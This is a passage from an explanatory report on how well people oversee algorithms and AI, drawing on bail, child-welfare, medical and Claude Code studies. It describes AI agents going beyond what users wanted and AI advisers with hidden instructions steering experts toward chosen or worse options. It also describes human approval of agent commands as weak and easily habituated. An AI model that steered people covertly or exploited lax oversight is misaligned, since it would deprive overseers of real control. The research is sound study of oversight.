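In the most detailed study of overrides by individuals, Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decided between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest. It recommended detention in the 16% of cases with the highest score for a new arrest. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. By law they could consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, so their overrides can be evaluated by a single standard.

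Defendants released by a lenient judge will usually commit more misconduct than those released by a strict one, even if both judges are equally good at recognising risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 83% of defendants, the benchmark was the misconduct rate among the 83% whom the algorithm scored as safest. Matching the rates separates how well judges distinguish risky defendants from safe ones from how readily they detain people.

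Some of the defendants in the benchmark group had gone to jail, so the researchers could not observe how they would have behaved if released. To estimate this, they relied on the court having assigned cases almost at random among judges working at the same time. If one judge releases 98% of the defendants below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate for the whole group, including defendants whom stricter judges would have detained. Where no judge was that lenient, they fitted a line through the judges' release and misconduct rates and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

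On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than choosing their overrides at random would have, much like the overseer whose catch rate equals the false-veto rate. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm. These shares are more reliable than the estimates for individual judges, which are generally too imprecise to show which group a judge belongs to.

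The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar defendants. They also had similar years of experience, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups had the same kind of information. Judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a report that included facts the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness or an officer's warning about a threat to a witness.

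The judges seem to have differed in how they used those extra facts. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own decisions from the data available to the first. The better judges were more accurate than this imitation of them, so the part of their decisions that it could not predict was informative. For the other judges, who were less accurate than their imitation, that part was mostly noise. This comparison partly separates deliberate exceptions from uneven weighing of the same facts, which no study known to Grove and Meehl had done.

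The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the aggravating factors in the report. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed serious violence while on pretrial release, but misconduct did not detectably change. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race.

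Public pressure did not improve the overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed more of the recommendations to detain just before their re-election votes, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

Studies of medical guidelines offer a partial parallel. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others of treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures from the guidelines, and many physicians did no better than chance. They also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and others, in which physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication. This may be because they know more about medicine, so a departure is not in itself evidence of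 error.

### Child-welfare screeners

Results like those from the bail court have led some scholars to doubt human oversight in general. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviewed 41 policies and concluded from the research that people cannot reliably do what such policies ask of them. The main evidence on the other side comes from *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), which investigated an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

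Screeners at the county's hotline decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarised public records in a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool estimated a very high risk that a child would have to leave home, it marked the case for mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The county later discovered that faulty database queries had entered zeros for some of the data used to calculate the scores. The researchers calculated the correct scores and checked how screeners had responded to the wrong ones.

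Screeners had often not followed the displayed scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of cases whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Cases that should have carried the mandatory mark led to an investigation about equally often whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

The screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They rejected 43% of the mandatory marks given by mistake, compared with 34% of all mandatory marks. At lower scores, they treated inflated scores much like accurate ones.

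In this study, an error is a difference between the displayed score and the one a working tool would have produced. The results therefore show that people can catch a malfunction, but not whether they would improve on a working tool. The outcomes of the investigations are some evidence that the screeners were also right about the families. Among investigated cases with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose score was too low, but in only 15% of the others. This evidence is limited because nobody investigated the cases that screeners dismissed, so their outcomes are missing. Some scores also differed because information about a family changed as its case developed, and an investigation could cause such a change. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect these changes to have affected the scores less than the fault did.

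Unlike the tool, the screeners had the content of the call and could open the county's records themselves. The fault had affected the tool's inputs but not the original records, so a screener who looked up a family and found several earlier reports had a strong reason to distrust a low score. The bail judges had no comparable fault to find, and the report they read gave them little chance to check facts independently.

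Training may also have helped, since these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. It is unclear whether people who had used the scores from their first day would do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the tool did not explain its scores or display the facts behind them. If it had, screeners might have noticed the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped looking at the records.

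### What successful overriders had in common

In most of the successful cases, the person had information from outside the tool. Physicians could question patients, and screeners had the call and the original records. Access to such information is not enough, because nearly all the bail judges had it and only a few used it well.

The cue also had to be strong. A family history missing from a score, or a reason to halve a sales forecast, is closer to Meehl's broken leg than a vague sense that a number is slightly off. This fits the poor results of small adjustments, which planners can make without specific evidence.

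It is less clear whether feedback improves overrides, because none of these studies varied the feedback that people received. Bail judges never learn what a detained defendant would have done. But planners do receive sales figures, and many of their adjustments still do harm. The better judges also had no more experience than the others.

### From narrow tools to general AI

The tools in these studies were simple, and a general AI system could use much of the information they left out, such as a physician's notes or a transcript of a hotline call. Overseers who did well because they had information the tool lacked may lose that advantage.

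The lesson from Allegheny County applies more easily to advanced AI, because a capable system can also work from bad data. Suppose a coding agent reads an outdated list of databases in use and proposes to delete a live one. A developer who checks the server directly can catch the error without being a better programmer than the agent. But the developer needs evidence separate from the agent's report, and time to consult it.

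Most of the field studies also concern predictions about the future, where even the best forecaster is often wrong and people learn little from a single case. De-Arteaga and colleagues contrast this with a program labelling a picture of a dog as a cat, a mistake that people can see at once. Some mistakes by general AI are also easy to see, as when a developer notices that a command names the wrong folder, so overseers may do better with these outputs than bail judges have done with predictions. Other outputs, such as a long-term business plan or a subtle change to a large program, may be as hard to judge as a defendant's future behaviour.

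McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review of 53 articles that compared people alone, algorithms alone, and people with algorithmic help. People with algorithmic help did best in only 16 of them. McLaughlin and Spiess also cite a later meta-analysis in which combinations of people and AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as overseeing with a veto does.

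## Why overseers approve without checking

Many of the bail judges and demand planners in the field studies overruled their tools too readily. People who supervise AI agents seem more prone to the opposite fault, approving almost everything. They may stop reading requests after seeing many harmless ones, judge an output by a standard that came from the AI itself, trust the AI over evidence they could have checked, or expect more trouble from a mistaken veto than from a mistaken approval. The remedy depends on the cause. Sending fewer requests may help a developer who has stopped reading them, but it will do nothing for a physician who reads everything but fears a lawsuit.

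### Habituation to repeated requests

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequences. A developer who has approved 100 harmless commands has learned that the next one is probably harmless too, and may approve it without reading it.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares human approval of a coding agent's commands with approval by an AI model. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

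The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two blocked, which is enough to calculate how many both blocked and how many neither did.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

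A person placed behind the check would have caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers had caught these commands at the same rate as the others, they would have stopped about 16. People and the check tended to miss the same commands, so adding a person helped even less than expected from the low human catch rate alone. The figure of 6 is a rough estimate, because a person who saw only what the check had let through might face a different number of requests and read them differently.

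Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. Habituation would produce this pattern, but testers who got through 50 requests may also have been faster and less careful from the start. Habituation during the session cannot be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even near the beginning. They may have brought the habit from their own work, failed to understand the commands, or seen little reason to protect a workspace that was not theirs.

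Records of ordinary use also suggest that people approve commands without checking them, but they are much weaker evidence than the planted commands. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Nearly all commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove that people have stopped reading.

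Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not accept everything they are shown. A plan describes a whole approach, which the user probably has an opinion about, whereas a single command comes in the middle of other work and may mean little to someone who did not write it. But users can reject a sound plan because they prefer another, so the 39% does not measure how many errors they catch.

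Many users have partly or wholly given up the veto. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval request. Anthropic considers most of these rules broad enough to allow practically anything. About 62% of users had at some point turned off approval requests, either entirely or for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests off.

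Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. An AI model also graded the harm.

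Anthropic sells the product and published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, responded to the article in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He finds the main conclusion believable and accepts that constant requests wear people out, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

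A more basic limit is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers rejected ordinary commands. If they rejected 3%, as actual users do, their d′ would be about 0.8. If they rejected 13.6%, it would be zero, and the 143 catches would be luck. Even a d′ of 0.8 is weak discrimination, but vetoes at that level could still be worthwhile. If 1% of commands were wrong, the vetoes would help whenever a wrong command did more than about 22 times as much damage as a false veto. The automated check's false-veto rate can be estimated from an earlier version, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

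The testers also worked on an invented project, so they had few intentions of their own to compare with each command. Users doing real work know what they meant, and the check can get this wrong. In that earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes may not mean that it can overwrite the project's history. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people approve obviously dangerous commands, but much weaker evidence about how often they would catch a misunderstanding in their own work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

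### Anchoring on the AI's answer

Overseers who read every word may still fail to examine an output independently, because they usually see the AI's answer before forming their own. People tend to stay close to the first number or proposal they see. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this tendency, known as anchoring, in 1974.

Expertise does not reliably protect people from being swayed by a figure they are shown. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with altered asking prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years of experience, yet the prices influenced them as strongly as the undergraduates who were also tested. The students admitted being influenced, while most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

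*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, Anthropic, October 2026) reports a trial of whether an AI agent influences experts in a similar way. The 50 participants were specialists in causal inference, the statistics of estimating what causes what. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme, then recommended either extending it to all the cooperative's farms or ending it.

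*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an analysis in which participants had to make four choices: whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs, which of two statistical comparisons to use, whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled, and whether to give larger producers more weight. A competent analyst could defend either option in each case. A separate coin flip for each participant and choice determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

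Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

The timing suggests that anchoring was part of the reason. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German report on the trial, notes that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side. In 39%, the participant neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. Anchoring on the first proposal cannot explain everything, because participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Some of them were therefore persuaded or gave way.

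The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which could have been chance. However, its four preferences on the earlier choices were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, but if it holds up, a manager with a veto over the final recommendation would be reviewing a question that the earlier choices had largely settled. Checking the calculations for mistakes would not help, because there might be none.

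Participants' own accounts did not reveal the agent's influence either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. According to Cornelißen, those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest. An organisation that treats an expert's signature as proof of an independent check could therefore be mistaken even if the expert is honest.

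The trial shows deference but gives no catch rate or false-veto rate, because both options were defensible and there were no wrong outputs to catch. Following the agent may even have been sensible overall. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Participants who noticed how good the agent's code was had some reason to trust it, but they also trusted it on questions where its preference had been set by a coin flip.

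Several features of the trial may have made the effect unusually large. The agent had instructions to take a side, the single task used invented data, and the participants knew the methods but not the subject. Almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But an agent without such instructions still chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. If many analysts rely on the same agent, their agreement may reflect its tendencies and add little independent confirmation.

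Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options for a financial or emotional decision before and after consulting an AI adviser. The researchers had designed one option to be the best. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse one, which multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. In the financial decisions, the shift was as large as 38 percentage points, yet between 79% and 87% of participants called these advisers helpful. Rating the options beforehand did not protect them. Because these advisers were instructed to promote a worse option, the result does not show how often people accept an AI's ordinary mistakes.

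### Automation bias

Automation bias occurs when an overseer follows the output even though contrary evidence is available. Researchers first described it in aviation crews who relied on automated systems. It can occur with a single output, before any habit has formed.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested for automation bias in 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical references and, if they chose, recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the recommendations were error-free. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six.

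Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers, giving credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The share of cases in which the participant's first-choice diagnosis was correct was 18 points lower with flawed recommendations, also after adjustment.

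These averages include the three cases without errors. If the flawed group did as well as the others on those, its scores on the three flawed cases must have been about 28 points lower. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a flawed recommendation was probably larger.

The same errors might have misled physicians just as much if they had come from a colleague's note or a textbook, and the trial had no comparison group that received them that way. This is a good objection to the name "automation bias", which implies that people trust machines more than other sources. It is a weaker objection to the conclusion that physicians miss errors in AI output. But it affects the remedy, since warning people about AI in particular may do little if they believe any well-written mistake.

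The comparison also had no group without AI advice, so the 14-point difference combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice, and the two can't be separated. If physicians without AI would have scored 75%, good advice would have added about 10 points and flawed advice would have taken away only about 2. If they would have scored 85%, nearly all of the difference would be harm from flawed advice.

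Dratsch and colleagues tested how radiologists reading mammograms respond to wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

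Experience therefore reduced the effect but did not remove it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports something similar from a small study of 20 professionals, who thought aloud while using an AI agent to complete a data-science test from a real hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but they completed less, so an employer who counted only finished work would have preferred the people who checked less.

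Evidence from real clinics is less alarming. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, cites a study of automated heart-trace readings that wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. This is a serious failure, but the clinicians, who had real patients and could look at the traces themselves, still rejected about three quarters of the errors, far more than the testers blocked in Anthropic's experiment.

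*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that physicians copied a language model's assessments by comparing the notes of physicians who had the model's assistance with the notes of those who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the sets did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how often physicians catch the model's errors, because the notes would also look alike if the model usually suggested what the physicians would have written anyway.

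### Unequal blame for mistakes

An overseer can also notice that an output is probably wrong and approve it anyway. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyses people who suffer an extra personal loss when they depart from a recommendation and are wrong. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's advice may face public anger if the defendant commits a crime. The same crime would cause the judge less trouble if the algorithm had also recommended release.

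McLaughlin and Spiess call a person's preferences recommendation-dependent when the person's losses depend on what the algorithm recommended as well as on what happened. They give two possible reasons for such preferences. An institution may audit or criticise people who depart from its tools' recommendations. People also tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, and they may measure losses against the recommendation as if it were the normal outcome.

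Suppose an overseer believes that an output is wrong with probability p. By the break-even rule for vetoes, with B the saving from a correct one and C the cost of a false one, vetoing it helps on average if

p > C/(B + C).

The overseer's own losses may be different. Let M be what the overseer personally loses by approving an output that turns out to be wrong, and N what they lose by vetoing one that turns out to be good. An overseer who considers only these losses will veto if

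p > N/(M + N).

Approving is rational for the overseer but bad for the system whenever p lies between the two thresholds, that is, when

C/(B + C) < p < N/(M + N).

In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, the overseer cares about the real consequences as much as everyone else, so M equals B. The only distortion is that the overseer suffers an extra loss, Δ (delta), for a mistaken veto, so N equals C + Δ. If B and C are equal and Δ is three times as large as either, the threshold for a veto rises from a 50% chance of error to 80%. Suppose 100 outputs each have a 70% chance of being wrong. Vetoing them all would stop about 70 errors and block about 30 good outputs, a net gain of 40. But the overseer would avoid about 70 units of personal loss and incur about 120, so they approve all 100.

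Such an overseer may be very good at recognizing exceptions and may have valuable private information. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the overseer's decision then reflects less of that information, because a judge who knows that a defendant is safer than the score implies may still follow the recommendation to detain. They cite a 2023 study by Albright in which recommendations changed how bail judges weighed risks. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study who followed more recommendations to detain just before their re-election votes may also have been protecting themselves, although the study did not measure their motives.

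It can also be rational for overseers not to check when they bear only a small share of the loss from an error. Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are wrong, and that a developer who spends five minutes checking a command catches 60% of the wrong ones and never blocks a good one. If a wrong command costs the company 40 hours of repairs, each check saves 0.01 × 0.6 × 40 = 0.24 hours on average, or about 14 minutes, so the company gains from it. But if only four of those hours fall on the developer, the check saves them less than a minute and a half for five minutes of work. A developer who considered only their own time would approve every command unread, and would have even less reason to check if errors became rarer.

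Experiments with mock juries suggest that physicians have reason to fear wrongly disagreeing with an AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University on two invented malpractice cases, one in which a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain and one in which a radiologist missed lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second, higher shares than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist that nothing was wrong. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) covers the same research, which had more than 1,300 participants, and quotes Bernstein as saying that missing what an AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI involved.

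The jurors' reaction is partly reasonable. If an AI detected the bleeding, the scan probably contained visible signs of it, and the radiologist ignored a warning. But jurors hear only about cases that ended badly, not the many false alarms that the same radiologist correctly rejected. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, which suggests that some had assumed the AI was almost always right.

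How the radiologist used the AI also affected blame. In a follow-up experiment, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about another missed brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When the radiologist had first read it without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did. The mistake and the injury were the same, so the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI depends partly on the workflow. However, participants were responding to written summaries, and few courts have ruled on the question.

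A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits can accept every flag the AI raises and order more scans. Bernstein warns of this kind of "defensive medicine". If the flag was a false alarm, the patient suffers anxiety and the health system pays for the scan, but the patient seldom has much reason to sue, so the radiologist risks little by approving the AI's error.

Overseers can also be blamed for approving. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI or the hospitals that adopted it, because the physicians appeared to be in control. It also reports an Alabama case about a patient's death after screening for heart abnormalities, in which the software developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. A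 veto can thus shift responsibility to a person even if it gives them little ability to find errors. This raises M, which is unfair to physicians who could not have known better but gives other physicians a reason to check.

In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product harms a patient despite being used as intended. It wants developers, and hospitals that require particular products, to bear more of the responsibility. The effect on the veto would depend on how legislators wrote the protection. If it covered physicians who followed an AI but not those who rejected its advice, M would fall towards zero while N stayed the same, and the threshold N/(M + N) would approach 1. A physician who thought only about liability would then approve even an output that was almost certainly wrong. Protecting careful decisions both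 to follow and to reject the AI would not create this imbalance.

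## Why overseers reject good outputs

A false veto usually starts when the AI's output differs from what the overseer expected, and the overseer has to decide which of them has missed something. People may wrongly favor their own judgment because they overrate what they know about a case, treat a striking detail as decisive, judge the AI's mistakes more harshly than their own, or want some say in the result.

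### Overrating one's own knowledge

*Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2022) summarises research on when people accept an AI's advice. The more confident people are in their first answer, the less likely they are to accept advice that contradicts it, however much confidence they have in the AI. Confidence is rarely a good guide to accuracy, so this can lead them to reject correct advice. Advice that contradicts their answer also takes time to think through, and busy experts may ignore it for that reason alone.

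*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimated how much of people's rejection of good AI outputs comes from overconfidence and how much from distrust of the AI. In a 2024 online experiment, 1,501 US adults each judged whether 30 statements derived from Wikipedia were true. They could look things up, and they saw an estimate by GPT-4o, then a leading model, of the probability that each statement was true. Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it was unsure, but lost that advantage by departing from its estimates when it was confident.

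The participants were also too sure of their own answers. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. In a second round, the researchers withheld the AI's estimate for some statements, which let them work out how people combined their own information with the AI's. Correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1, because they already gave its estimates nearly the right weight. The calculation assumes that everyone combined the information in the same way, but the gap is large.

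### A detail that looks decisive

The professor's hip cast was vivid and settled the question, but many vivid facts are not decisive. Some bail judges, for example, gave too much weight to a defendant's out-of-state address.

Cardiologists may make a similar mistake with a familiar measurement. Severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart, usually causes a large pressure difference across the valve. But a weak heart may pump too little blood to produce one, so a low reading does not rule out severe disease. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026), five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds with and without an AI's help. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases. The cardiologists identified 79.4% of them unaided and 83.8% with the AI, a difference that could be due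 to chance.

The cardiologists rejected about 16% of the AI's correct flags. They rejected fewer than 3% when the pressure reading was high, but 28% when it was low. They may have treated the low reading as conclusive, although the study did not record their reasons. They had some grounds for caution, since the AI also flagged 18 of the 50 moderate cases. The study is small, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the AI.

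### Losing confidence after seeing mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" and reported five experiments. In three, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done on their course. In the other two, they predicted how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Participants first saw the results of 10 or 15 forecasts by the model, by a person (usually themselves), by both, or by neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's forecasts would determine their pay in the next round.

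The model was more accurate than people in every experiment. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and almost twice as large for the airlines. Yet in all four experiments that tested this, participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Seeing a person's larger mistakes did not significantly reduce participants' willingness to rely on that person.

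Of the participants who saw both the model's results and a person's, 83% saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than those who had not seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments this difference could have been due to chance. Some may have expected the model to be nearly perfect and learned something useful from its mistakes, but they were choosing between the model and a person they had seen do worse.

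Dietvorst and colleagues also found signs of overconfidence. When they paid participants for forecasts within 20 percentage ranks of the right answer instead of 5, participants became more confident in themselves but not in the model. They chose the model less often because their own forecasts seemed good enough for the easier target.

Everyone who saw the model perform in these experiments saw at least 10 forecasts, so the results do not show that one mistake is enough to destroy confidence. Participants also made a single choice that applied to all the paid forecasts, which is more like a developer deciding to stop using a coding agent than rejecting a particular command. A similar loss of confidence could still cause false vetoes. For instance, a developer who has watched an agent misread a file name might then reject its sound change to a database.

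Later work found that people often start out in favour of algorithms. In six experiments reported in *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with the 2015 experiments, in which people who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human forecasts. Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. However, an overseer has usually seen the AI make mistakes and has their own opinion to defend, and both make aversion more likely.

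Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August 2026 JAMA essay by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. It reports that roughly 75% of studies find algorithm aversion and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. This suggests aversion is common, but a count of studies does not measure how strong it is or when it occurs. The essay argues that AI working alone may soon surpass physicians in some kinds of care, and two of its authors have financial interests in AI companies.

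### Wanting a part in the result

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), a follow-up with three experiments, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A slight change leaves little room to add information the algorithm lacks, so people probably value it partly because it gives them some say in the result. Wanting a say may also explain some of the small adjustments that demand planners make without improving their forecasts.

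An overseer may also veto a good output to feel useful. A manager who has approved an agent's last 50 plans may feel that they are contributing nothing and send the next one back for a change that makes no difference. If the change takes a few minutes, it keeps the manager involved with little delay. But rejection can do much more harm when it cancels the work or replaces a good decision with a worse one.

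### Giving advice the same weight in every case

Even people with no particular bias against AI can reject good outputs because they combine the AI's answer with their own badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) describe a habit they call naïve advice weighting. People take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and they keep the weights the same from case to case, whether or not they have valuable private information.

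Suppose an AI predicts that two products will each sell 100 units. A planner has a vague feeling that the first will sell 140, but knows nothing that the AI does not. The planner expects the second to sell 40, knowing that a customer has just cancelled an order for 60. The products sell 100 and 40 units. If the planner always takes the midpoint between the AI's prediction and their own, the forecasts are 120 and 70. The first is 20 units too high because the planner changed a good forecast without a reason, and the second is 30 too high because the planner did not trust a decisive fact enough.

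No constant weight fixes both mistakes. If the planner gives their own view a weight w between 0 and 1, the errors are 40w for the first product and 60(1 − w) for the second, so raising w reduces the second error but increases the first. If nine products in ten are like the first, w = 0 gives the lowest average error, but the planner then ignores every cancelled order. The planner would do far better to keep the AI's forecast in ordinary cases and depart from it fully when they know about a cancellation.

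The same habit can affect a veto, even though a veto is a yes-or-no choice. Suppose an AI estimates a 20% chance that a defendant will miss court, a judge estimates 90%, and the judge detains anyone above 50%. If the judge gives the two estimates equal weight, the average is 55%, and the judge overrides the AI's recommendation to release. The judge does this whether the 90% estimate is based on the defendant's manner or on a plane ticket for the day before the hearing.

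### Radiologists and accurate AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how professionals combine AI predictions with their own knowledge by asking 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. For each reading, the radiologists had an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

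The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the study, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved their answers when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and worsened them when it was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved the radiologists' accuracy. Their judgments also added useful information, since an ideal combination of those judgments and the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than the AI alone.

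To explain the result, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people update their beliefs. The odds of a condition are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. Let O be the odds that a radiologist would give without the AI. Let L be the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more common its prediction is among patients with the condition than among those without it. The radiologist's final odds are

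O^d × L^b.

Here d is the weight on the radiologist's own judgment and b is the weight on the AI's evidence. Both equal 1 for someone who combines two independent pieces of evidence correctly. The radiologists' d was about 0.88 and their b was about 0.26, so they greatly underused the AI's predictions.

They also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. The correct L measures only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and gives a 20% chance of disease, and the AI's prediction is eight times as common among patients with the disease as among those without it. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's answer rises to about 34%. If the AI had found something new, the answer should have risen to 67%. But if the AI had only responded to the same shadow, the answer should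 have stayed at 20%, and the radiologist has counted the shadow twice.

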